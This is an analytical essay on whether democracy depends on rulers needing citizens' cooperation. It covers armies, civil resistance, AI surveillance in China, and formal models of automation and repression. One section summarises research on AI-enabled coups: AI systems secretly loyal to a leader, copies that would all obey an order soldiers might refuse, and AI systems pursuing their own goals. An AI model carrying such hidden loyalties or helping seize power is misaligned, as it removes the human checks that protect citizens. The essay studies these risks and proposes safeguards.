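Oil money can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers, but he still has to spend it on soldiers and officials, and they can desert him. In February 1979, after the Shah of Iran had fled abroad, the commanders of his well-equipped army declared themselves neutral, and the government he had left behind fell the same day. The philosopher David Hume described this weakness in 1741, writing that a sultan might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

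### Why force needs cooperation

When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that the president had ordered him to drag the members out, and that he had not carried out the order. The 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law.

Refusing an order matters less if somebody else will carry it out. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the third in line dismissed the prosecutor. The resignations still did Nixon great damage, because the public learned from them that something was wrong.

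A single person can also ruin a plan by exposing it. Suppose a plan to cancel an election needs 1,000 people to keep quiet, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of talking. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. That chance rises to 61 percent with 100 people and 90 percent with 20. Real conspirators pick people they trust and put pressure on one another, so the odds would differ, but a plan that needs fewer helpers is easier to hide.

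### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers also needed soldiers to fight foreign enemies, and for about a century they needed them by the million. Before then, an army of that size would have starved, because soldiers had to bring their food by wagon or take it from the land they crossed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that railways removed this limit. Once states could move and feed such large armies, they had a reason to conscript men from every class.

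The data cover the wartime armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The average army had about 180,000 men in the eighteenth century and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Allowing for lasting differences between countries, armies were about two million larger after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, had no measurable effect on army size across the great powers.

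After 1970, the share of the population that countries mobilised for war fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Onorato and colleagues think cruise missiles and other precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. They are less sure of this than of the effect of railways, partly because the great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

A government can conscript soldiers, but it can't easily make them fight hard. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) uses this to explain why an elite that fears a foreign army might extend the vote. Doing so makes the elite's promise to share its wealth believable. The vote serves the same purpose in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of revolution, where the elite fears its own poor.

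In this model, the elite extends the vote only when the foreign threat is moderate. If the elite would lose little in a defeat, it concedes nothing. If it would lose nearly everything, soldiers can trust it to keep paying them, because it cannot risk their refusing to fight in the next war, and so the elite can keep power. The theory also applies only to mass armies, since a government that relies on professional volunteers can pay them a wage.

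The dates of many reforms fit the theory. Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden introduced universal suffrage in 1918 or 1919, and France and Italy did so in 1946. But the Netherlands and Sweden had stayed neutral in the First World War, so their governments were not rewarding men who had fought in it.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tests the link between conscription and the vote more systematically. It counts 47 extensions of male suffrage in 1,371 country-years (each is one country observed for one year), covering countries where some men still could not vote. It then estimates the chance of an extension in any given year, after allowing for income, urbanisation and other differences.

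| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Britain fits this pattern. It introduced conscription in 1916 and removed the property requirement for male voters in 1918. Conscription had no comparable effect on reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom states rarely conscripted, so a general wave of reform is less likely to explain the result.

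Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription made dictatorships more likely to become democracies or protected democracies from coups. Conscripts took part in the coup that overthrew Chile's elected government in 1973. Any who opposed it would have found it hard to organise a refusal inside an army that trained them to obey.

### The vote outlasted the mass army

In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age to 18. It was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam, and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain had lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after it stopped calling up conscripts.

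Democracy also spread quickly while mass armies were disappearing, as Andersen and Ross's figures for countries without oil showed.

Governments' need for soldiers probably helped some men win the vote, but rich democracies have gone half a century without needing mass armies, and their citizens still vote. This is evidence against any version of the dependence argument in which people lose a right soon after its original cause disappears. It is weaker evidence about what AI might do, because governments that stopped conscripting people still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

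In *Forged Through Fire*, the political scientist John Ferejohn and his co-author Frances Rosenbluth trace the connection between armies and rights back to ancient Athens and Rome. Medieval heavy cavalry, for example, required few peasants, so aristocrats kept power to themselves, but gunpowder weapons required large infantries, and elites had to concede some rights. Ferejohn accepts that a government may need mass participation for reasons other than war. But according to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, he fears that democracy may atrophy if ordinary people are not essential for war or any other collective effort, and asks whether technology will leave them as nothing more than "consumers and voters".

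### When soldiers will not fire on a crowd

A small professional army may be enough to fight a war, but its members can still refuse to shoot their fellow citizens. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, examined how often this happens. It compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a region. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, and violent ones 26 percent.

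They also recorded whether the security forces defected, meaning a large-scale breakdown in obedience rather than a few desertions. Defections occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In a statistical model of 94 nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46.

The estimated effect is very large but comes from so few campaigns that it is too imprecise to take literally. Soldiers may also defect because they can see that the government is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only in its peak year, so they could not tell whether the defections or the government's decline came first. In nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, the security forces did not defect on a large scale. Officials or other civilians may have withdrawn their support instead, as happened in many of the revolutions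 of 1989.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) gives other examples of people whose support a government can lose. Many white business owners in South Africa turned against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

Nonviolent campaigns now fail more often. They succeeded as much as 65 percent of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34 percent between 2010 and 2019. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab puts the failure rate since 2010 at about 90 percent for mass movements that demand democracy.

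Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements explain more of this decline than changes in the governments they face. The average campaign at its peak involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent after 2010. Organisers have relied more on marches, which are easy to arrange online, than on strikes, which do more damage. Organising online also helps the police identify participants. The decline began well before today's AI, so AI cannot be its main cause.

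Governments can also make defections less likely without replacing anybody, by dividing their security forces into specialised organisations. In a study summarised by Peace Science Digest, moving from minimal to moderate division cut the likelihood of defection in an average country from 76 percent to 14 percent.

Other scholars dispute Stephan and Chenoweth's data. Alexei Anisin added nineteenth-century campaigns and others they had left out, and in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) he put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48 percent, not far below the original figure. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) make a more serious criticism, having found that the 2011 book that grew out of the article misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that modest changes to the statistical models altered its conclusions.

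Much of this dispute is about whether peaceful movements do better than violent ones. The dependence argument requires only that governments are in danger when their forces stop obeying. Cases such as Iran and Serbia support that claim better than the estimate of 46 does.

Defections can also end in military rule. Madagascar had some of the youth-led protests that *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* describes. In October 2025 an elite army unit there joined the protesters and the president fled, but the unit's colonel then took power.

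### Stopping protests before they start

A government doesn't have to ask soldiers to fire on a crowd if it can prevent the crowd from forming. This used to take an enormous number of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, or roughly one for every sixty inhabitants. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government still fell after some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October and the security forces held back.

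Cameras and facial recognition can now do part of the informers' work. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched news-based records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

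It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because governments buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials cannot control. Weather that usually led to more unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won the contracts later wrote more software for both private customers and the state, so spending on repression helped pay for better AI.

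Places that bought more facial recognition may also have had more police or stricter censorship, which could explain part of the result. The records of unrest come from news reports, which officials can suppress. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government stay in control. The systems studied mostly replace the work of watching people, and police officers still have to make the arrests.

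### If AI obeyed instead

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if AI replaced the people who carry out orders. Soldiers could no longer stop a coup by refusing to fire, and officials could no longer stop one by leaking the plan. Employees of an AI company might also know too little to object, or might no longer be needed.

The main risks identified in the report are AI systems that are loyal to whoever leads an institution and systems with a secret loyalty that their users cannot detect. The report also covers the risk that a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems. A head of government, a general or the head of an AI company could exploit these conditions.

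Its proposals would replace some of the lost human checks. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and independent auditors would check them for hidden loyalties. Several branches of government would have access to capable AI, so that courts and parliaments could keep up with the executive. No single person would control a large part of the armed forces' AI.

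If copies of one AI model replaced 980 of the 1,000 people in the example about keeping a secret, the copies would probably all react to an order in much the same way, so their training would matter a great deal. If the developers had trained the model well, every copy would refuse, and the plan would be more certain to fail than if it had depended on people. If they had trained it badly or planted a secret loyalty, every copy would obey, and only the 20 remaining people might reveal the plan.

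These safeguards can also conflict. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that secretly builds in a way to disable its systems if a government uses them to seize power. An audit for hidden loyalties would remove that protection. Similarly, government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more power to abuse.

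A company can also refuse openly, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. But a government can look for another supplier, much as Nixon looked for another official.

### How far replacement has gone

No country in 2026 has an army, a police force or a civil service that could operate without people. Ukraine uses drones on a large scale in its war but still needs many soldiers. According to *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy set out to produce a million in 2024. In January 2025, Zelenskyy said that 880,000 people were serving in the country's forces. Ukraine had lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 the year before because it was short of soldiers.

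Drones still need people to build, transport and repair them, and to choose their targets. If AI takes over more of the flying and targeting, technicians and suppliers will have more of the power to refuse to cooperate. There are fewer of them than there were infantrymen, so a ruler could screen them more carefully and pay them better. They would also rarely face the people their machines were attacking, and facing an unarmed crowd may be part of what makes soldiers disobey.

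Police have adopted AI much faster for surveillance than for the use of force. By 2019, at least 75 of 176 countries, including many democracies, were using AI for surveillance, according to an index Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute.

In public offices, even simple software can remove a human check. In 2016 the Australian government automated its search for people who had been overpaid welfare, a scheme known as Robodebt. Officials had previously sent about 20,000 letters a year. The automated system sent 169,000 in six months. Many were for money that people did not owe, because the system assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight. An official who checked each case might have noticed that a claimant had worked for only half the year.

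Other people eventually stopped the scheme. Claimants compared their letters, journalists reported on them, and lawyers took the government to court. In 2019 the government conceded that one such debt was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Even with independent courts and a free press, Australia took more than three years to correct a mistake that a caseworker could have caught in an afternoon.

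AI could make that kind of correction faster. Software similar to Rosie, which checks Brazilian politicians' expenses, could compare thousands of official letters and show that they contain the same error. Hadshar allows that AI might also help citizens organise, but the internet also helped them organise in the 2010s, and fewer protest movements succeeded.

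## What does a formal model of automation and revolt predict?

If AI makes it cheaper to watch crowds and break them up, rulers have to decide whether to repress people or pay them to stay calm. An open letter signed by 100 millionaires for the 2025 Davos summit described the choice as "taxes or pitchforks". In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) quote the letter and ask what the owners of machines would do if they controlled the state. They conclude that as machines take over more of the work, the owners come to prefer repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak.

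The paper builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites extended the vote. It presents a mathematical model and no new data, so it can show which assumptions lead to repression but not how likely repression is in any particular country.

### Who joins a revolt

In the model, a unit of capital, such as a robot, can do any task as well as a worker, so firms use whichever is cheaper. If robots cost less, firms use them for more tasks until robots and workers cost the same. In a free market, the wage and the return on a unit of capital both equal 1, and output is *K* + *L*, where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* is the number of workers.

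In the model, workers own no capital. Some of them get a chance to revolt, and each must decide whether to join without knowing how many others will. A worker who joins gives up her wage, *w*. If enough people join, the revolt succeeds, the workers seize the income from capital, and she gains a reward, *b*. If too few join, she gets nothing.

The number needed depends on how strong the regime is, and workers have slightly different information about that. Let *x* be the fraction of potential rebels needed to overthrow the strongest regime that can fall. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a worker who is undecided about joining thinks every turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely. She therefore puts the chance of success at 1 − *x*. Since she is undecided, the gamble must be worth exactly as much to her as her wage:

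(1 − *x*) × *b* = *w*

Before anyone has information about the regime's strength, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the regime survives with probability 1 − *x*, which equals *w*/*b*. The model sets the reward *b* at *β* times the capital income per worker. In a free market *b* equals *βK*/*L*, so the regime survives with probability *L*/(*βK*).

With 10 workers, a *β* of 4 and 5 units of capital, the reward is 2 and the regime has a 50 percent chance of surviving. With 10 units of capital, the reward is 4 and the chance falls to 25 percent. Workers are no poorer, since the wage is 1 in both cases, but the regime is in more danger because there is more to seize.

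The reward stands for the satisfaction of having taken part in a movement that won. It is separate from the loot, which is shared among all workers, including those who stayed at home. With a *β* of 4, a rebel values this satisfaction at four times a worker's share of all the income from capital. Nobody has measured *β*, and the assumption that the satisfaction grows in proportion to the owners' income is convenient but hard to check.

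### Why owners might want fewer machines

A firm that buys a robot hardly changes the risk of revolt, so it ignores the risk. But when every firm buys robots, all of them become less safe. In the example, doubling owners' capital from 5 to 10 units leaves their expected income at 2.5, because their chance of keeping what they have falls from 50 to 25 percent.

This is true in general. The owners' expected income is their income multiplied by the chance of keeping it, which equals total wages divided by *β*. If a state acting for the owners could only limit automation, it would try to maximize total wages purely out of self-interest.

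The table applies the model's formulas to 10 workers, 10 units of capital and a *β* of 4, in the special case where each task always takes the same share of spending.

| | Tasks done by machines | Total wages | Owners' income if they survive | Chance they survive | Owners' expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State limits automation | 22% | 13.2 | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 |
| Free market | 50% | 10 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
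| Owners ignore the risk of revolt | 78% | 3.7 | 13.2 | 7% | 0.9 |

In the last row, owners automate even more than a free market would. This lowers output from 20 to 16.9, but it also pushes wages down so far that the owners' income rises. They would choose this outcome if they could remove the threat of revolt.

Acemoglu and colleagues mention rulers who are said to have rejected labour-saving machines. The Roman emperor Vespasian paid an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, because he wanted the poor to have work. Elizabeth I turned down William Lee's knitting machine for much the same reason.

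### Taxes or force

Limiting automation makes owners safer but forgoes much of the income machines could earn them, so the model includes two other tools for the state, redistribution and repression. They are easiest to compare when machines do nearly everything and almost all income goes to capital.

With redistribution, the state taxes income at a rate *τ* and spends the money on public services, which workers lose if they revolt. Let *α* be the value workers place on a unit of public spending compared with a unit of wages. These services now do what wages did before, which is to give workers something to lose, and the regime survives with probability *ατ*/*β*. Owners keep 1 − *τ* of output, *Y*, so they can expect

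(*α*/*β*) × *τ*(1 − *τ*) × *Y*

This is largest when the tax rate is one half, which gives them *αY*/(4*β*).

Repression costs a fraction *R* of output and reduces the chance of a successful revolt to *χ*. Owners can then expect (1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*)*Y*. They prefer repression if

*β* > *α* / [4(1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*)]

One of the paper's illustrations sets *α* at 4, *χ* at 0.05, *R* at 0.65 and *β* at 3.25. Owners repress because *β* is above the threshold of about 3.01. If repression cost 70 percent of output instead of 65, the threshold would rise to 3.51 and they would redistribute.

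| Policy when *β* is 3.25 | Share of output owners keep if they survive | Chance they survive | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 50% | 62% | 31% |
| Repression costing 65% of output | 35% | 95% | 33% |
| Repression costing 70% of output | 30% | 95% | 29% |

Owners who repress at a cost of 65 percent end up with less income than owners who redistribute, if both survive. They accept the lower income because repression makes them safer. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI may make repression cheaper, as the evidence on facial recognition in China suggests. In the model, lowering the cost of repression by five percentage points is enough to end the welfare state.

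While capital is scarcer, wages still give workers a reason not to revolt, so the state can prevent revolt with less public spending, and owners do better under redistribution than under repression. As automation reduces wages, the state has to spend more to prevent revolt, whereas repression always costs the same share of output. A country can therefore begin with redistribution and switch to repression later.

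With the paper's values and the same special case as before, capital grows gradually, but the switch comes suddenly, at about 15 units of capital per worker. Just before it, the state taxes income at 49 percent to pay for public services, and wages make up 8 percent of national income. Just after it, the services are gone and wages make up less than half a percent of national income.

The result still holds when the model is extended so that firms can also invent new tasks for people. Firms create fewer of these tasks than owners as a group would like, because each firm ignores how new tasks affect the risk of revolt. But the threshold for repression does not change.

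### How far to trust the prediction

If repression cost 30 percent of output, the threshold would be only 1.50. But when *α* is 4, the model requires *β* to be above 2, because with a weaker threat a generous enough welfare state would remove the danger of revolt entirely. So at that cost, owners repress in every case the model covers. Owners can prefer redistribution in the long run only if repression costs more than about 47 percent of output.

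Outside wartime, hardly any government spends even a tenth of national output on its army and police. If *R* covered only those budgets, the model would predict repression in almost every highly automated country where owners controlled the state. A more realistic *R* would also include lost trade, the emigration of skilled people and the poor work of those who stay, but nobody has shown that these add up to nearly half of output.

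The long-run prediction also assumes that no revolt succeeds in the meantime. In the paper's example, capital takes about seven periods to double under redistribution, and the owners have roughly a 70 percent chance of surviving each period, so they have only about a one in ten chance of still being in power when capital has doubled. (The model doesn't specify how long a period is.) Workers would probably take the capital before the owners could switch to repression.

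### A stronger threat can bring repression

In the theory of how the West extended the vote, elites did so because they feared revolt. In this model, a strong enough threat of revolt makes owners choose force instead. As *β* rises, each unit of public spending protects owners less, while the risk that remains under repression is small and doesn't depend on how angry people are.

This is hard to reconcile with the dependence argument, which predicts that rulers will neglect people who can no longer hurt them. In the model, automation makes people more dangerous, and rulers repress them for that reason. If the dependence argument is right, citizens should look for new ways to threaten the powerful, but in the model a greater threat might lead owners to switch from welfare to repression. It would be safer to make repression harder or less reliable. Soldiers who refuse orders do this, and so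 would AI systems that refuse to help with a coup.

The dependence argument is about people whom owners can ignore, while Acemoglu and colleagues are concerned with those whom owners find too expensive to appease. Some of the conflict between them therefore disappears when the paper's formulas are extended to the weak threats it excludes, meaning lower values of *β*. Suppose *α* stays at 4 and repression costs 30 percent of output. If *β* is 0, nobody wants to revolt and owners give nothing. If *β* is 1, a tax of 25 percent removes the danger of revolt and leaves owners with 75 percent of output, which is better than the 66.5 percent they could expect from repression. Owners concede more as *β* rises, until it reaches about 1.34 and the tax about 33 percent, and beyond that they repress.

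The abrupt change also depends on assuming that a more determined population is no harder to repress. If a rise in *β* from 2.9 to 3.25 also raised the cost of repression from 65 to 70 percent of output, owners would redistribute at both values.

### When owners would back a coup

In the model so far, owners control the state. An extension starts instead with a democracy in which workers are the majority. They set the highest tax the government can collect, which is limited because owners can hide their capital or move it abroad. Owners can either accept the tax and safely keep the rest, since nobody needs to revolt, or overthrow the democracy and pay for repression.

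When machines do nearly everything, owners gain from a coup if the tax rate is above

1 − (1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*)

The limit is about 67 percent if repression costs 65 percent of output, about 34 percent if repression costs 30 percent, and 14.5 percent if it costs 10 percent. The strength of the threat, *β*, does not affect the limit, because voters who already set the taxes have no reason to revolt, and repression always leaves the same risk.

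In this model, a democracy is safer if it is bad at collecting taxes. Denmark and France collect more than 40 percent of national income in taxes without any sign of a coup, but much of that money comes from wages, and capital owners there still need workers.

The voters in the model are also short-sighted, since they choose the highest possible tax even when doing so will end their democracy. More careful voters would keep the tax just below the level that would provoke a coup. In the earlier example of a country whose income has grown to 1,500, a tax of 33 percent would raise 495, about eight times what workers earned in total when income was 100. Voters could live very well on that, but the cost of a coup would determine how much they could ask for. If AI made repression cheaper, they would have to accept less. Elections could continue, with every party promising roughly the same tax rate.

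### Strikes, shares and disloyal guards

Workers in the model can revolt, but they can't stop production by striking. The potential rebels are such a small share of the workforce that output hardly changes when they leave their jobs. They therefore lack the kind of power on which the dependence argument is based.

In the free-market version with 10 workers, if four in five went on strike and firms moved machines into their jobs, output would fall by 53 percent with 5 units of capital, 40 percent with 10 units, and only 5 percent with 150. The model leaves out strikes, so it understates how risky repression would be early on. Including them would probably make owners more generous at first without changing the eventual outcome.

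The historical cases that Acemoglu and colleagues cite fit this idea loosely. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state used force. During the American coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, the authorities found new ways to compensate the miners. The United States needed coal to heat its homes in 1902 and to fight a war in 1943, so it could not wait for the strikers to give up. But it was also a democracy, and two countries are too few to tell whether democracy or the need for coal explains the difference.

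The assumption that workers own no capital also matters, because workers with capital to lose are less inclined to revolt, and owners have less reason to repress them. Suppose workers owned half of the capital in the first example and would lose it if they revolted. With 10 units of capital, the regime's chance of survival would be 75 percent instead of 25 percent, and it would never fall below 25 percent, however much capital the country accumulated.

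Jacobs and Zamparelli, in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, study voters who receive both wages and income from capital. How much automation each household wants depends on the mix. If wealth is more concentrated than labour, a majority votes for less automation than would maximise output. The typical voter accepts a lower national income to protect wages, which are most people's main source of income.

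The model also assumes that a repressive state stays loyal to the owners. A police force that can suppress workers can also seize a company. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the richest man in the country, and a state company later acquired most of his oil business. If repression cost 30 percent of output and carried a one in four chance of losing everything to the rulers, owners facing the weakest threat the model allows would do just as well by redistributing. Fear of the state might therefore restrain owners more than fear of revolt does.

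### Owners who need customers

Owners may also want to pay people because they need customers, even if they don't fear revolt. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) assumes that owners already hold all political power and asks whether they would tax themselves to keep their customers. In this model, AI replaces the skilled workers who run modern factories, so the middle class disappears and all workers live on unskilled wages.

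People buy necessities first and luxuries only if they can afford them. Suppose each worker earns 10, and every good costs 1, half of which is profit. Without a tax, each worker buys the 10 most necessary goods. The company that makes the fifth good already sells to everyone, so it wants no tax. The company that makes the twelfth sells nothing, so it would like a tax of one third on profits to pay for a basic income of 2 per worker, which would let everybody afford 12 goods.

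If this luxury producer decides, people get a basic income. But if the government can't collect enough tax to fund it, the producer may prefer to block AI and keep the skilled middle class in work, because those workers are its customers.

If companies instead compete by paying politicians, redistribution falls to zero. In the example, the tax reduces the owners' total profit from 5 per worker to 4, because most of the money for the new sales comes from other owners. The makers of necessities can therefore outbid the makers of luxuries. Saint-Paul finds an exception when owners care enough about staying in business for its own sake, because luxury producers will then pay more to stop AI.

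So owners' need for customers is a weak replacement for their need for workers. It helps most when one powerful company sells things that poor people can't afford, and it helps little when money determines policy. It also depends on workers still earning wages, because all profits in the model come from sales to workers. If wages were zero, there would be no sales, no profits and nothing to tax. In reality, owners could sell to one another, which would give them even less reason to support everyone else.

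### If workers decide

In Roy and Saha's *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (2025), workers choose between two parties that compete for their votes with promises about how far to limit automation and how to share the gains.

If automation is highly productive, the winning policy is to automate as much as possible and give the entire surplus to the working population. Any worker might lose their job, but most can expect to end up with more than their old wage. If automation is less productive, the parties limit it to protect skilled workers, including the worker in the middle of the skill range, whose support a party needs for a majority. Less skilled workers may lose their jobs and get no compensation. Any profits go only to the protected workers, according to Durham University Business School's *Governments may approve AI taking human jobs where profits soar*.

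This suggests that voters would not always share the gains fairly, because they protect a majority, and the people AI replaces first may not belong to it. Moderately useful AI can take those people's jobs without producing enough to compensate them, so it may be worse for them than very powerful AI.

A later paper, *Electoral politics over automation in a dual economy* (Roy and Saha, 2025), considers a developing country where people who lose jobs in modern industry move into the traditional sector and push down wages there. If the traditional sector is large, its workers have enough votes to block automation altogether. A moderate amount of automation goes ahead if modern industry is large. Some low-skilled workers in modern industry may welcome it, since severance pay and a job elsewhere can be worth more than their present wage.

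Roy and Saha do not give owners the option of overthrowing the government. In the case most generous to voters, voters take everything that automation adds. If machines produced nearly all of a country's income, voters would be taking nearly all of it, far more than the 67 percent at which the owners in *Automation and Repression* would back a coup even if repression cost 65 percent of output. To prevent a coup, voters would have to settle for less or make sure that owners could find neither soldiers nor machines to carry it out.

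## Is the end of democracy a default outcome or a necessary one?

Automation makes the end of democracy necessary if democracy ends whenever a country does not need its citizens, and only the default if democracy ends in such a country unless people act to prevent it. Voters who held taxes just below the level that would provoke a coup would be acting to save their democracy, but they could succeed only if its end is a default.

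### What one counter-example would refute

Suppose that by 2080 machines have done nearly all the work in some country for forty years, and its governments still lose elections and leave office. The claim that democracy necessarily ends in such countries would be false, because it allows no exceptions. The default claim, that democracy ends unless people act to preserve it, might still be true. It would be consistent with this case if the country stayed democratic because its citizens rewrote the constitution in the 2030s, while they could still strike. Only a country that stayed democratic without taking any such steps would disprove the default claim.

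| In a country that does not need its citizens | Democracy ends | Democracy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| People acted to protect it | Fits both claims | Refutes necessity only |
| Nobody did | Fits both claims | Refutes both claims |

No democracy has yet stopped depending on its people's work. Even Norway, with its oil revenue, still needs it. No existing case can therefore settle whether the end of democracy is a default outcome or a necessary one, so both sides have to argue from countries that resemble an automated democracy in some respects.

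The default claim also needs a clearer definition of "act". If voting for a party that promises to tax AI companies counts as acting, then a country whose democracy survived through ordinary elections would fit the claim, when it should count against it. A more useful claim is that democracy ends unless people do more than ordinary electoral politics would lead them to do anyway. Pessimists and Boix would then disagree about whether elections are enough.

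Few writers argue that AI must end democracy, but *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Michael Dickens, comes close. It argues that whoever controls artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, could defeat all opposition. For example, neither Congress nor the army could stop the head of a military ASI programme from seizing power. But the essay allows for two scenarios that might avoid the end of liberal democracy. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), Dickens later considered how a gradual process might keep power balanced, though he would prefer to pause AI development.

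Forecasts of extreme inequality usually describe a default too. *Dos Capital*, by Mowshowitz, lists the assumptions behind one prediction that the owners of AI will end up with almost everything. Two are that governments never redistribute much and always respect property claims, however large. Both are political choices that voters could change.

### Elections as a way of repairing harm

Boix argues that elections give politicians a reason to respond when a new technology hurts many voters, because those who ignore them risk losing office. Politicians might pay for retraining or block the technology. If the policy works, social tension falls and people have less reason to turn against democracy. Boix calls this re-equilibration, and he expects it to work only if the shock is not too abrupt or large and politicians still answer to the public. He also warns that AI may make it harder to reach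 agreement on such policies. Twentieth-century employers gained from public schools and hospitals because they needed healthy, educated workers, whereas AI firms that hire few people may resist paying for them.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are more confident. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states. They also point out that voters do not need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people in charge.

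Their other argument comes from selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need. As in Lizzeri and Persico's account of the extension of the vote, favours become too expensive when a leader needs many supporters. In a country of 1,000 people, say, the leader has 1,000 to spend on either gifts to her supporters or a flood defence that is worth 5 to everyone. If she needs ten supporters, she gives gifts, because each supporter gets 100. If she needs 501, each would get only about 2, so she builds the flood defence. She has the same incentive whether the voters are engineers or have never worked.

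But the example assumes that she needs the votes. A leader needs the support of whoever can keep her in office or remove her, and in a working democracy soldiers, judges and officials ensure that voters have that power. If AI systems replaced the soldiers, judges and officials and obeyed her, she could need only the few people who control the systems instead of 501 voters, even if the election law stayed the same.

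Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have no special reason to share their wealth if the risk of revolution fell to zero. They doubt the risk will fall that far, because new technology may also give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, and AI systems might have their own goals and make demands on leaders. Neither possibility is very reassuring, since in the model of automation and repression a more dangerous public can lead owners to choose force, and AI systems that bargained with leaders might bargain only for themselves.

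The comparison with Marx has a similar weakness. Industrial democracies did correct many of the problems he described, but they did so when factories, armies and treasuries depended on the people who were complaining.

### No rich democracy had failed by 2007

Boix's main evidence for stability is historical. Between 1800 and 2007, democracies became dictatorships 69 times. Half of these breakdowns happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and another third between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened above $10,000 (in 1996 dollars, roughly $20,000 today).

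Rich democracies could still be at risk of failing even if none had failed so far. Suppose the years each had lasted added up to 1,000. If each country had a 0.3 percent chance of failing in any year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in that time. With thirty such countries, that risk would mean a breakdown about every eleven years.

Boix also considers whether low inequality, rather than high income, kept rich democracies stable in the twentieth century. If so, growing inequality could endanger them. He gives two reasons to think otherwise. Rich countries have mostly eliminated the poverty that used to cause riots and coups, and a study of every sovereign country since 1900 found that high development cancels the harm that inequality does to democratic stability. One explanation is that the very rich barely notice higher taxes. But every rich democracy in these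 data also needed its workers, so the data cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of depending on workers.

### Did Hungary break the record?

Whether the pattern in Boix's record has held since 2007 depends on what counts as a breakdown. Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010, when its income was already well above Boix's line. His party, Fidesz, rewrote the constitution and the election rules, and its allies came to control most of the news media. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that collects ratings from thousands of country experts, has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since the late 2010s, so by its measure a rich democracy had broken down.

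In April 2026, Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats on a turnout of 79 percent, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by the pro-democracy network D-Hub. Orbán left office in May, and Fidesz re-elected him as its leader in June, according to Executive Digest's *Viktor Orbán reeleito presidente do Fidesz após derrota nas eleições de abril* (2026). A defeated prime minister staying in politics to lead the opposition fits Przeworski's definition of democracy.

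| | Hungary under Orbán | United States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ruling party lost and left office? | Yes, in 2026 | Yes, most recently in January 2025 |
| V-Dem category | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy, no longer liberal |
| Did a rich democracy break down? | Yes for V-Dem, no for Przeworski | No for either |

The result of Przeworski's test can come late. For sixteen years, nobody could be sure that Orbán would leave office if he lost. V-Dem's defenders can also reply that elections sometimes end autocracies, so his defeat does not prove that Hungary had been a democracy all along.

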